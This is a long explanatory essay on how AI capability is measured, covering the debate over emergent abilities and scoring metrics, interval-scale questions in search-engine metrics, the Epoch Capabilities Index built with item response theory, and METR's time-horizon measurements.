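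Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. First they replaced accuracy with *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the answer. The curves became much smoother, without the jumps. Then they went back to accuracy but generated more test questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums, the same as a model that can't add at all. With more questions, small models scored above chance, and Schaeffer and colleagues described the improvement in accuracy as smooth and predictable.

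They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the 2022 examples, and found that most of its measures showed no emergence. Finally, they tried to create emergence on purpose in a vision model. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, which researchers usually judge by more lenient measures. When Schaeffer applied a strict measure to a vision model, the same kind of jump appeared.

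The experiments with extra questions and with edit distance correct different mistakes. The extra questions corrected the ranking by showing that models tied at zero weren't equally bad. Relabelling the scores couldn't have done this, because a monotone transformation preserves ties. The steepness of the later rise depends on the spacing between scores. Under the simple model, p and p¹⁰ put all systems in the same order, so the ranking can't show which of them gives the true shape of progress.

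### What survived the reply

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that a smoother measure, based on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, improved even among small models whose ordinary scores hadn't moved. But they thought this explanation was incomplete. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer, so there is no long chain of token probabilities to multiply. The smoother measure also didn't let them predict the model size at which the ordinary score would rise.

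Edit distance ignores the size of a numerical error. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model gives 2724 for a sum that equals 9724, only one digit needs correcting, though the error is 7,000. An answer of 9723 also needs one digit corrected, but it is off by only 1. Giving partial credit for correct digits would therefore space the same models differently from giving it for numerical closeness, and neither method follows from the idea of knowing how to add.

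The survey also objects that the charts with extra test questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look no larger than a rise from 1% to 10%. It suggests that the larger rise should count as a jump. The rise is a jump when measured by the number of sums answered correctly, but not when measured as a ratio, so the objection and the original claim are both correct about the same curve. The survey adds that the test for emergence on BIG-Bench was strict, because it required the total range of scores to exceed 100 times the median step between models. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10, a ratio of only 8.5.

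According to the survey, later experiments by Du and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese test when they used measures that reflect the model's confidence in the right answer. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical model size, or a critical share of biographies, the models learned almost none of the biographical facts. The transition also appeared in loss, a smooth measure that falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text.

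Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks when they analysed 5,755 models. They covered far more models than the 2022 charts did, but their models differ in many ways besides size. If each kind of model improves suddenly at a different size, the average over many kinds will still rise gradually.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer the most convincing reconciliation so far. Training begins from random values, so two runs of the same design can end differently. They trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on counting and addition. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The share of successful runs grew smoothly with size, but the typical run changed abruptly once success became more common than failure. A chart with only one run per size can therefore show a leap or a steady climb by chance.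 In experiments with larger language models on MMLU data, the runs still formed more than one group even under a smooth measure.

Part of this result doesn't depend on how the scale spaces the scores. Near the critical size, a successful run of a smaller model can beat a failed run of a slightly larger one, and this remains true on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The share of runs that succeed doesn't depend on the spacing either, because it is a count with a true zero. The width of the gap between the successful and failed runs does depend on the scale.

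Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that researchers should look for emergence inside the network rather than in its scores. On their account, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised so that a simpler description of its internal workings explains the new behaviour. Berti and colleagues agree, but add that most of the 137 abilities have not been tested by this standard. If researchers found such a reorganisation, they would have a reason to call the change qualitative regardless of how they marked the test, but they still would not know how much more capable the model had become.

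### The score that users care about

For someone using the system, the all-or-nothing score may be the real quantity and per-step accuracy the distortion, though the 2023 reply can leave the opposite impression. An accountant gains nothing from a total with nine correct digits out of ten, and a program that crashes on its last line does not deliver nine tenths of its value. If the user needs the whole task done, 11%, 35% and 60% are the relevant numbers, and the sudden rise on 30-step tasks is a sudden rise in usefulness.

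But three different measures of the same models can all be sensible, because users need different things. As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, the gains are 10 points and then 5, so progress appears to slow. For a user who gets one attempt at a ten-step task, the success rate rises by about 24 points and then 25, so progress is steady. A user who can easily recognise a correct answer to the same task can keep trying until one appears. If the attempts are independent, that takes an average of 9.3 attempts at the first accuracy level, 2.9 at the second and 1.7 at the third, so the first improvement reduces the average by 6.4 attempts and the second by 1.2.

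A developer who wants warning of a dangerous ability should watch the per-step score, because it rises while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero. The developer needs the all-or-nothing score to judge what a system can do today.

### Equally spaced ranks

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have argued over whether their measures are interval scales. One measure, *reciprocal rank*, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. A search engine scores 1 if that result comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and 0.25 if it comes fourth.

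Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) show in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* how averages of this score can mislead. For two queries, engine A puts the first relevant result in positions 1 and 4, while engine B puts it in position 2 both times. A has the better average reciprocal rank (0.625 to 0.5), but B has the better average position (2 to 2.5). Both measures rank the engines the same way on each query, but their averages rank them in opposite orders, just as two companies' averages changed places when we relabelled the scores of their AI systems.

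Their remedy is to keep a measure's order and discard its spacing. They list every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results of a given length, sort the patterns by score, and replace each score with its place in the sorted list. Tied patterns share a place. One common measure, applied to the first three results, gives eight possible scores:

0, 0.235, 0.296, 0.469, 0.531, 0.704, 0.765, 1

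On the new scale these become 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. When Ferrante and colleagues applied the procedure to standard collections of search results, the new spacing changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which engines differed significantly.

However, equal gaps between numbers don't establish equal differences in what they measure. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, applies the remedy to reciprocal rank, where it makes a move from position 99 to 100 count as much as a move from 1 to 2, which hardly any user would accept. He argues that the spacing must be justified by something other than the numbers, such as how useful people find the results or how much they would pay for them. Reciprocal rank has the right spacing for users if they lose as much when the relevant result drops from first to second as when it drops from second place out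 of the results.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) answer in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that equally spaced steps are one of the axioms from which measurement theory constructs an interval scale. They add that they never claimed their procedure makes a measure reflect usefulness better. The procedure keeps the user's order and permits statements that remain true under any affine transformation.

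Moffat has the stronger case. The axiom requires objects whose differences are equal, and numbering the possible results one after another doesn't make the differences between them equal. Observed values on an interval scale also don't have to be evenly spaced. Moffat gives the example of the first day of each month, which falls at uneven intervals even though time has an interval scale. The size of a step in the remedy also depends on how many patterns are possible. For one measure, the number of distinct scores grows from 12 for lists of four results to 24 for lists of five and 768 for lists of ten.

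Numbering AI systems by their place in the agreed ranking would have the same weakness. Suppose three systems have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and a company then releases eight slightly different models that fall between the second and the third. The third system moves to rank 11, and its lead over the second grows from 1 to 9, although neither system has changed.

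## The Epoch Capabilities Index: spacing from a statistical model

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because early systems score close to zero on the hard ones and later systems score close to 100% on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per system, so people can compare systems released years apart, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The index gives distances between systems as well as a ranking, and people use those distances to say how fast AI is improving.

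### How the index works

The method comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists and statisticians developed for exams. The theory treats each person's ability as a latent trait, meaning an unobserved quantity that a statistician infers from a pattern of results, and gives each question a difficulty. In the ECI, AI systems take the place of people and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

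expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which modern chess ratings also use. A curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score is called a *link function*. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

The remaining symbol, α, is the benchmark's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates systems of slightly different capability. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 140, but α is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. A system at 150 should score 73% on the first and 95% on the second, while a system at 130 should score 27% and 5%.

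Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer estimates them from the benchmark scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 numbers this way from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 systems and 38 benchmarks.

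A small example shows how the method compares systems that share no benchmark. Benchmark E has a difficulty of 130, and benchmark H has a difficulty of 150. Both have an α of 0.2. System X took only E and scored 50%, so its capability is 130. System Z took only H and scored 50%, so its capability is 150. System Y took both and scored 88% on E and 12% on H. On the logistic curve, 88% corresponds to an α(C − D) of about 2, which puts Y about ten points above X, at 140. Its 12% on H puts it about ten points below Z, which is also 140.

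The size of these gaps depends on α. If H had an α of 0.4, Y would be only five points below Z. The fit estimates one benchmark's discrimination relative to another's from systems tested on both. If two systems' log-odds differ by 1 on E and by 2 on H, H discriminates twice as sharply.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you halve every C and D and double every α. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, they put GPT-4 at 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

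For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

With the estimates above, GPT-4 scores 130 + 20 × (1.60 − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81), or 125. This affine transformation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between systems. A system needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Because all the scores are estimated together, new results for one system can slightly change the scores of others.

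Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, at 136.6 and o3, released in April 2025, at 147.1. It finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since o1-mini was released.

### Are ten points the same everywhere?

According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, and in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index was launched, for example, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the length of task a system could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Two successive ten-point gains might therefore take a system from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks and then to sixteen-hour tasks, with the second gain adding four times as many hours as the first.

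Calling the index linear amounts to claiming that it is an interval scale. Epoch AI relies on this claim when it reads changes in the index's slope as faster or slower progress. For example, its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index to compare the systems tested in academic papers with the best system available at the time. The median paper's system was 10.45 points behind, which they describe as about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). An agreed ranking alone shows that the median paper tested a system weaker than the best available. But the figure of 1.3 holds only if a point means the same amount at every level, since the papers tested systems from all over the scale.

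Some evidence counts against linearity if "impressive" is taken literally. Ho and colleagues estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 of their units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, but they acknowledge that many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less striking, or that their estimates for early systems are unreliable because they are based on few scores. Both explanations are reasonable, and a third is that the relative size of the two steps comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as the physician and researcher Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026).

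### Where the spacing comes from

Suppose three successive systems score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. To convert the scores into capabilities, we apply the inverse of the link function. The table shows the results for five link functions, each with α set to 1.

| Link function | First gap | Second gap | Second gap as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 1.90 | 95% |
| Normal | 1.17 | 0.88 | 75% |
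| Complementary log-log | 1.12 | 0.61 | 55% |
| Log-log | 1.69 | 1.84 | 109% |
| Clipped straight line | 0.38 | 0.10 | 26% |

Elo originally used the normal curve for chess. The complementary log-log curve leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly, and the log-log curve is its mirror image. The clipped line rises evenly from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. All five curves rank the systems in the same order, but the size of the second advance ranges from about a quarter of the first to slightly larger than the first, depending on the curve. Each row has its own units, so only the last column can be compared across curves.

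Better data could rule out some curves, at least if every benchmark must have the same one. Lewis points out that chess officials replaced the normal curve with the logistic because the normal curve predicted too few upsets between players of very different strength. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are likewise the most useful for telling the curves apart, but lucky guesses and wrong answer keys distort those scores the most.

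Ho and colleagues tried the clipped line in place of the logistic curve, and it fitted about equally well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic. The fit therefore gives no good reason to prefer the logistic spacing. In the table, these two curves disagree more about the second gap than the logistic and the normal do. The full index is less sensitive to the choice of curve, because it doesn't measure a strong system only by its last few points on an easy benchmark.

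If systems solve every task below their capability and none above it, using a logistic curve means assuming that the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks form a symmetrical bell shape around D, while using a clipped line means assuming that they are evenly spread. The ECI lets benchmarks differ in how hard they are and how widely their tasks are spread, but it assumes the same shape of spread for all of them. The people who wrote the science questions and the coding tasks had no reason to follow a common shape. A benchmark with many easy tasks, many hard ones and few in between would not fit the assumed shape.

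Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve partly because scores tend to follow such a curve over time and as developers use more computing power for training. They also note that their capability estimates rise linearly over time, even though the fit uses no dates. For a single benchmark, this is what the choice of curve guarantees. If scores rise over time t as σ(a(t − t₀)), setting that equal to σ(α(C − D)) gives

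C = D + (a/α)(t − t₀)

which is a straight line. Another curve would have bent it. A straight trend across many benchmarks isn't guaranteed in this way, because a/α could differ from one benchmark to the next. The long trend is therefore partly a finding about AI systems and partly a result of the chosen curve.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord described the general problem in 1975. If we replace every capability C with φ(C), where φ is any relabelling that preserves order, we can redraw each test's curve so that it gives the same expected score at φ(C) as the old curve gave at C. Every prediction then stays the same, so no set of test results can distinguish the two versions.

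The redrawn curves need not be complicated. Let S = 2^(ECI/10), so that every ten points on the index double S, and convert each benchmark's difficulty to T in the same way. The formula for the expected score becomes

expected score = S^k / (S^k + T^k)

where k is a constant for each benchmark, equal to 10α/ln 2 if α is measured per ECI point. The new formula has as many parameters as the old one and makes identical predictions. On this scale GPT-5 is four times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 points a year means that capability multiplies by about 2.6 every year. The relation between S and the ECI is the same as that between Bradley–Terry strength and Elo. Simplicity is a good reason to avoid strange curves, but it can't tell us whether progress on these benchmarks has been linear or exponential.

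### Rasch and Mokken

A different statistical model might justify the index's spacing, but Lewis describes a choice between models that assume a great deal and models that return only a ranking.

In the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, every question has the same discrimination. The gap between two systems then corresponds to the same ratio of odds on every question. Suppose system B has even odds of answering an easy question and odds of 1 to 10 on a hard one. If system A has odds of 2 to 1 on the easy question, the model predicts odds of 2 to 10 on the hard one. We can check this prediction, and if it holds, the measured gap between A and B doesn't depend on which questions we use. The Rasch model is the Bradley–Terry model with systems playing against questions instead of each other. Its capabilities are logarithms of odds, and they form an interval scale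 for the same reason that Elo ratings do.

The ECI lacks this property because its discrimination parameter, α, varies between benchmarks. A ten-point lead multiplies a system's odds by e^(10α), which is about 2.7 on a benchmark with an α of 0.1 and about 20 on one with an α of 0.3. Lewis says discrimination is in effect the unit of the ability scale in a Rasch model, so benchmarks with different discriminations measure ability in different units.

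Researchers could try to build an index only from benchmarks with nearly equal discriminations. They would need enough of these benchmarks to cover everything from weak systems to the strongest. The index would be hard to test fairly, because they would have selected its benchmarks for fitting the model. Even a perfect fit would give an interval scale only of success on those questions. As with votes on Arena, the odds of success don't measure how much better one system is at the underlying skill. Conjoint measurement, a theory that can derive a quantity from patterns of order, might strengthen the claim that success on the questions is a quantity, but it wouldn't show that this quantity is general intelligence.

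Mokken scaling is at the other end. It assumes that a more capable system never has a lower expected score on any test, but it lets each test have its own rising curve. That is much more plausible for a mixed collection of benchmarks. However, when every curve can take its own shape, Lord's relabelling can always be applied, so the method gives only a ranking.

The ECI lies between the two. It lets benchmarks differ in discrimination, so a given gap in scores has no fixed meaning in odds, and it assumes that they all follow the same form of curve, which is hard to justify. Lewis concludes that models of this kind "enjoy both problems at once". This is a little harsh, because letting discrimination vary is sensible when benchmarks do differ, and an index that used only benchmarks with equal discrimination would have far fewer scores to work with. But he is right that the Rasch model's claim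 to an interval scale doesn't carry over to the ECI.

The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a stranger difficulty, which Lewis discusses. A better test would make the spacing disappear, because item response models get their spacing from inconsistent results, such as a weaker system sometimes succeeding where a stronger one fails. Psychologists call a test a *Guttman scale* if everyone solves all the tasks up to their level and none above it. Such a test has no inconsistent results, so it shows that a system that solves ten tasks is better than one that solves nine, but not how much harder the tenth task was than the ninth.

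Lewis replies that a task with a sharp threshold gives less information than one that systems solve with varying probability, so the sharper test isn't really better. He adds that this holds only if the variation reflects ability, not just noise. The reply is less convincing for the ECI, which uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual tasks. A smooth curve may then come from the designer's mix of easy and hard tasks, even if every system is perfectly consistent.

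### The case for the index

The strongest evidence for the ECI concerns its ranking. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives its own capability scores from 923,158 records across 30 benchmarks of AI agents, systems that act in software environments. The resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's. The two rankings aren't fully independent, since both use benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The correlation is still good evidence for the ECI's order, but not for its spacing, because it uses only ranks.

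Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the index with Arena ratings and found a correlation of 0.93. Theirs is the ordinary kind of correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, but a value of 0.93 is compatible with very different spacings. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, although the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Lewis found that the ECI also has a correlation of about 0.97 with the systems' ranks alone.

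Even the order of systems varies somewhat between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini systems did better than predicted on GeoBench. The choice of benchmarks also affects the weights. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count roughly twice, although the questions are the same. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounts for an average of 81% of the variation, which is impressive for a single number per system.

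A single number is also useful. Gringras and Salahshoor call the ECI the "least-bad option" for their audit. Release dates, for example, can't separate Claude 3 Opus from Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out on the same day but differ in capability. This is a good reason to use the index, but it doesn't show that each point represents the same difference in capability.

There is some evidence about the spacing. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, randomly dropping some of the benchmarks each time. The median estimate of the best systems' yearly gain was 0.54 units, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The rate of progress therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But every refit used the logistic curve, so the refits don't test whether the rate depends on that choice.

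Lewis considers the choice of a common curve a relatively minor issue because it alters the details more than the broad picture. Suppose the best systems climb from 12% to 88% on one benchmark each year and then move on to a harder one. If all the benchmarks have the same discrimination (α = 1), the climb covers 3.98 units a year on the logistic curve and 2.35 on the normal curve. The units differ, but both curves show steady progress from year to year and differ only in the pattern of progress within each year.

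This argument works for symmetrical curves, including the two that Ho and colleagues compared. It can fail for lopsided ones, because the curve also affects the estimates of discrimination. Suppose only two systems have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, scoring 88% and 95% on the old one and 5% and 12% on the new one. On any symmetrical curve these gaps are equal, so the benchmarks discriminate equally. On the complementary log-log curve, the gap is 0.35 on the old benchmark and 0.91 on the new one, so the new one must discriminate about 2.6 times as sharply. A climb from 12% to 88% on the new benchmark therefore represents 38% as much progress as the same climb on the old one. If every later benchmark is linked in the same way, each year's progress is 38% of the previous year's on this curve, but about 2.6 times the previous year's on the log-log curve.

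Real benchmarks overlap more than the ones in this example, and a badly wrong curve would fit the extra scores poorly, so the example doesn't show that the ECI's long trend is badly distorted. But a good fit with a symmetrical alternative isn't enough to establish the trend's shape. Refitting with lopsided curves would be a useful test. Scores from many systems in the middle range of both old and new benchmarks would help most.

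The best support for the ECI's spacing comes from outside the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's measurements of how long a task each system can complete. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of task length for about 60% of the systems and used the rest to check it. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, so equal steps in capability corresponded to multiplying task length by roughly the same factor. This is a reason to accept the ECI's spacing if each doubling of task length is an equal advance, but someone who counts each additional hour equally has a reason to use the exponential of the index instead.

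## METR's time horizon: a scale in minutes

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses the ability of AI systems in minutes of human work. A system's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's chart of these horizons, which may be the best-known picture of AI progress, shows exponential growth.

Minutes form a ratio scale, so "the horizon doubled" has a definite meaning, unlike "the ECI doubled". People disagree about whether a doubled horizon also means doubled capability.

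### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Picking out a certain type of file from a list of four takes 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

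Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

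Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each system. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula is simpler:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

If a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, its odds of success are 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, 1 to 1 on a one-hour task, and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1.

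This has the same form as the exponential version of the ECI, with h in place of S and t in place of T. But Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of AI systems, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. We could still replace h and t with their logarithms and make the same predictions, but the new numbers wouldn't be minutes.

The horizon measures the time people need for a task, which is usually several times longer than an AI system spends on it. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

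### The series and its doubling times

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and published new estimates for 14 systems. The table combines some of these estimates with Kwa and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| System | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
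| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

How fast the horizon doubles depends on the period.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
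|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The ratio between two systems' horizons also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old set of tasks and 61 times on the new set, although neither system had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

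The minutes also depend on whose time METR counts. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix real faults in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. If contractors took ten times longer on every task, using their times would make every horizon ten times longer and leave the doubling time the same. But if the factor varies with task length, the doubling time changes too. On SWE-bench Verified, where task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer slightly familiar with the code would take, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates understate contractors' times most on the easy tasks, which would make the doubling time look shorter.

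In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293.

The same analysis shows how uncertain the highest values are. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. If we count Opus 4.6 as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon falls to 9 hours. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing those failures lowers the horizon. METR's procedure can therefore give a system with strictly better results a lower score and rank it lower. Using one fixed slope for all systems would prevent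 this, and METR found that a common slope also predicted unseen results best.

Long tasks are scarce, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The other lengths are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that one in five of these is off by more than a factor of four. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy the measurement is. METR warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

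*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the best systems' horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

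### The same progress on the ECI

The rough rule from the index's launch, five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, can be written as

ECI = 5 · log₂(h) + constant

so a gain of 15 points a year means three doublings a year, or one every four months. (At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, a doubling takes 4.3 months.) The table follows an imaginary system that starts at 130 points with a horizon of half an hour.

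| Month | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 135 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 140 | 2 hours |
| 12 | 145 | 4 hours |
| 24 | 160 | 32 hours |

The ECI rises by 15 points each year, while the horizon rises by three and a half hours in the first year and 28 hours in the second. On linear axes, the ECI follows a straight line and the horizon follows an exponential curve, though both describe the same systems.

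The conversion is only approximate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 25 points apart, so under the rule GPT-5's horizon should be 32 times longer. The actual ratio was 26 on METR's old tasks and 61 on the new ones. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 7.9 points, which should triple the horizon, but in METR's January estimates it grew more than fivefold.

### Is the exponential in the AI or in the minutes?

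Lewis says these two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. He gives two reasons to doubt that AI capability itself is growing exponentially.

His first reason is that a plot of systems' raw scores, the share of METR's tasks each one solves, looks much like a plot of the logarithm of their horizons. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 70% means five doublings, or a horizon 32 times longer. Because METR tries to run every system on every task, a system's total score contains nearly all the information that the logistic fit uses to estimate log h.

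The figure of 6 points is roughly what we should expect from METR's choice of tasks. Their lengths range from one second to 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks.

But this doesn't make the exponential an artefact of the test. If METR doubled the number of one-hour tasks, the raw scores would change, but the length at which a system succeeds half the time might not. In this respect the horizon is better than a benchmark percentage. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so the finding that later systems can do exponentially longer tasks is empirical. Lewis accepts this, and his second argument is about what the minutes measure.

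He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

On this formula, if one task takes someone a minute, a task one step harder takes ten minutes, the next takes 100, and the one after that nearly 17 hours. If an AI system advanced by one equal step of difficulty a year, its horizon would grow tenfold every year, although nothing about the system itself was growing exponentially. Lewis notes that he can recall a product from the multiplication table much faster than a child can work it out, but would need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly. He doubts that we would call the student's ability thousands of times greater than his.

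Evidence supports the formula. When psychologists time people on tests, the logarithms of the times usually follow a bell curve (a lognormal distribution), and differences in ability multiply or divide the times. The gap between METR's contractors and its own staff fits this pattern. A task's length therefore depends on who is timed, and a two-hour task would have been a one-hour task if METR had hired people who worked twice as fast.

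However, the evidence supports both readings. If a better programmer finishes every task in half the time, we can say that her ability is 0.3 units higher, as the formula does, or that she is twice as able. We faced the same choice between Elo and Bradley–Terry strength. Lewis acknowledges that the numbers fit either reading, and that our intuitions about ability might be logarithmic, as our senses of brightness and loudness roughly are.

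Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this by using a kind of Rasch model to estimate how hard each task is for AI systems, then comparing that difficulty with the time humans take. Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time, except that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. When they allowed for this flat stretch, their predictions on tasks held back from the fit improved on all twelve of their measures.

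They also found that the systems' Rasch abilities, suitably rescaled, were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons. This is a better reason to treat the logarithm as equally spaced than there is for the ECI, but only as a measure of the odds of success on METR's tasks. Someone who cares about how long a job they can hand over has no reason to prefer the logarithm to minutes.

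### Testing the reductio

Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, a gap of 426 minutes. Lewis argues that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update of one company's model would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Adding a constant to the scale doesn't change this comparison, because the gaps stay the same.

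This comparison is weak. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 431 minutes. Most systems' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10% when METR removed those tasks, so the step from its predecessor to Opus 4.6 would probably be about half as large as all earlier progress. At the lower end of its confidence interval, five hours, Opus 4.6 would be barely ahead of its predecessor. Lewis himself notes that on the 80% horizon the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

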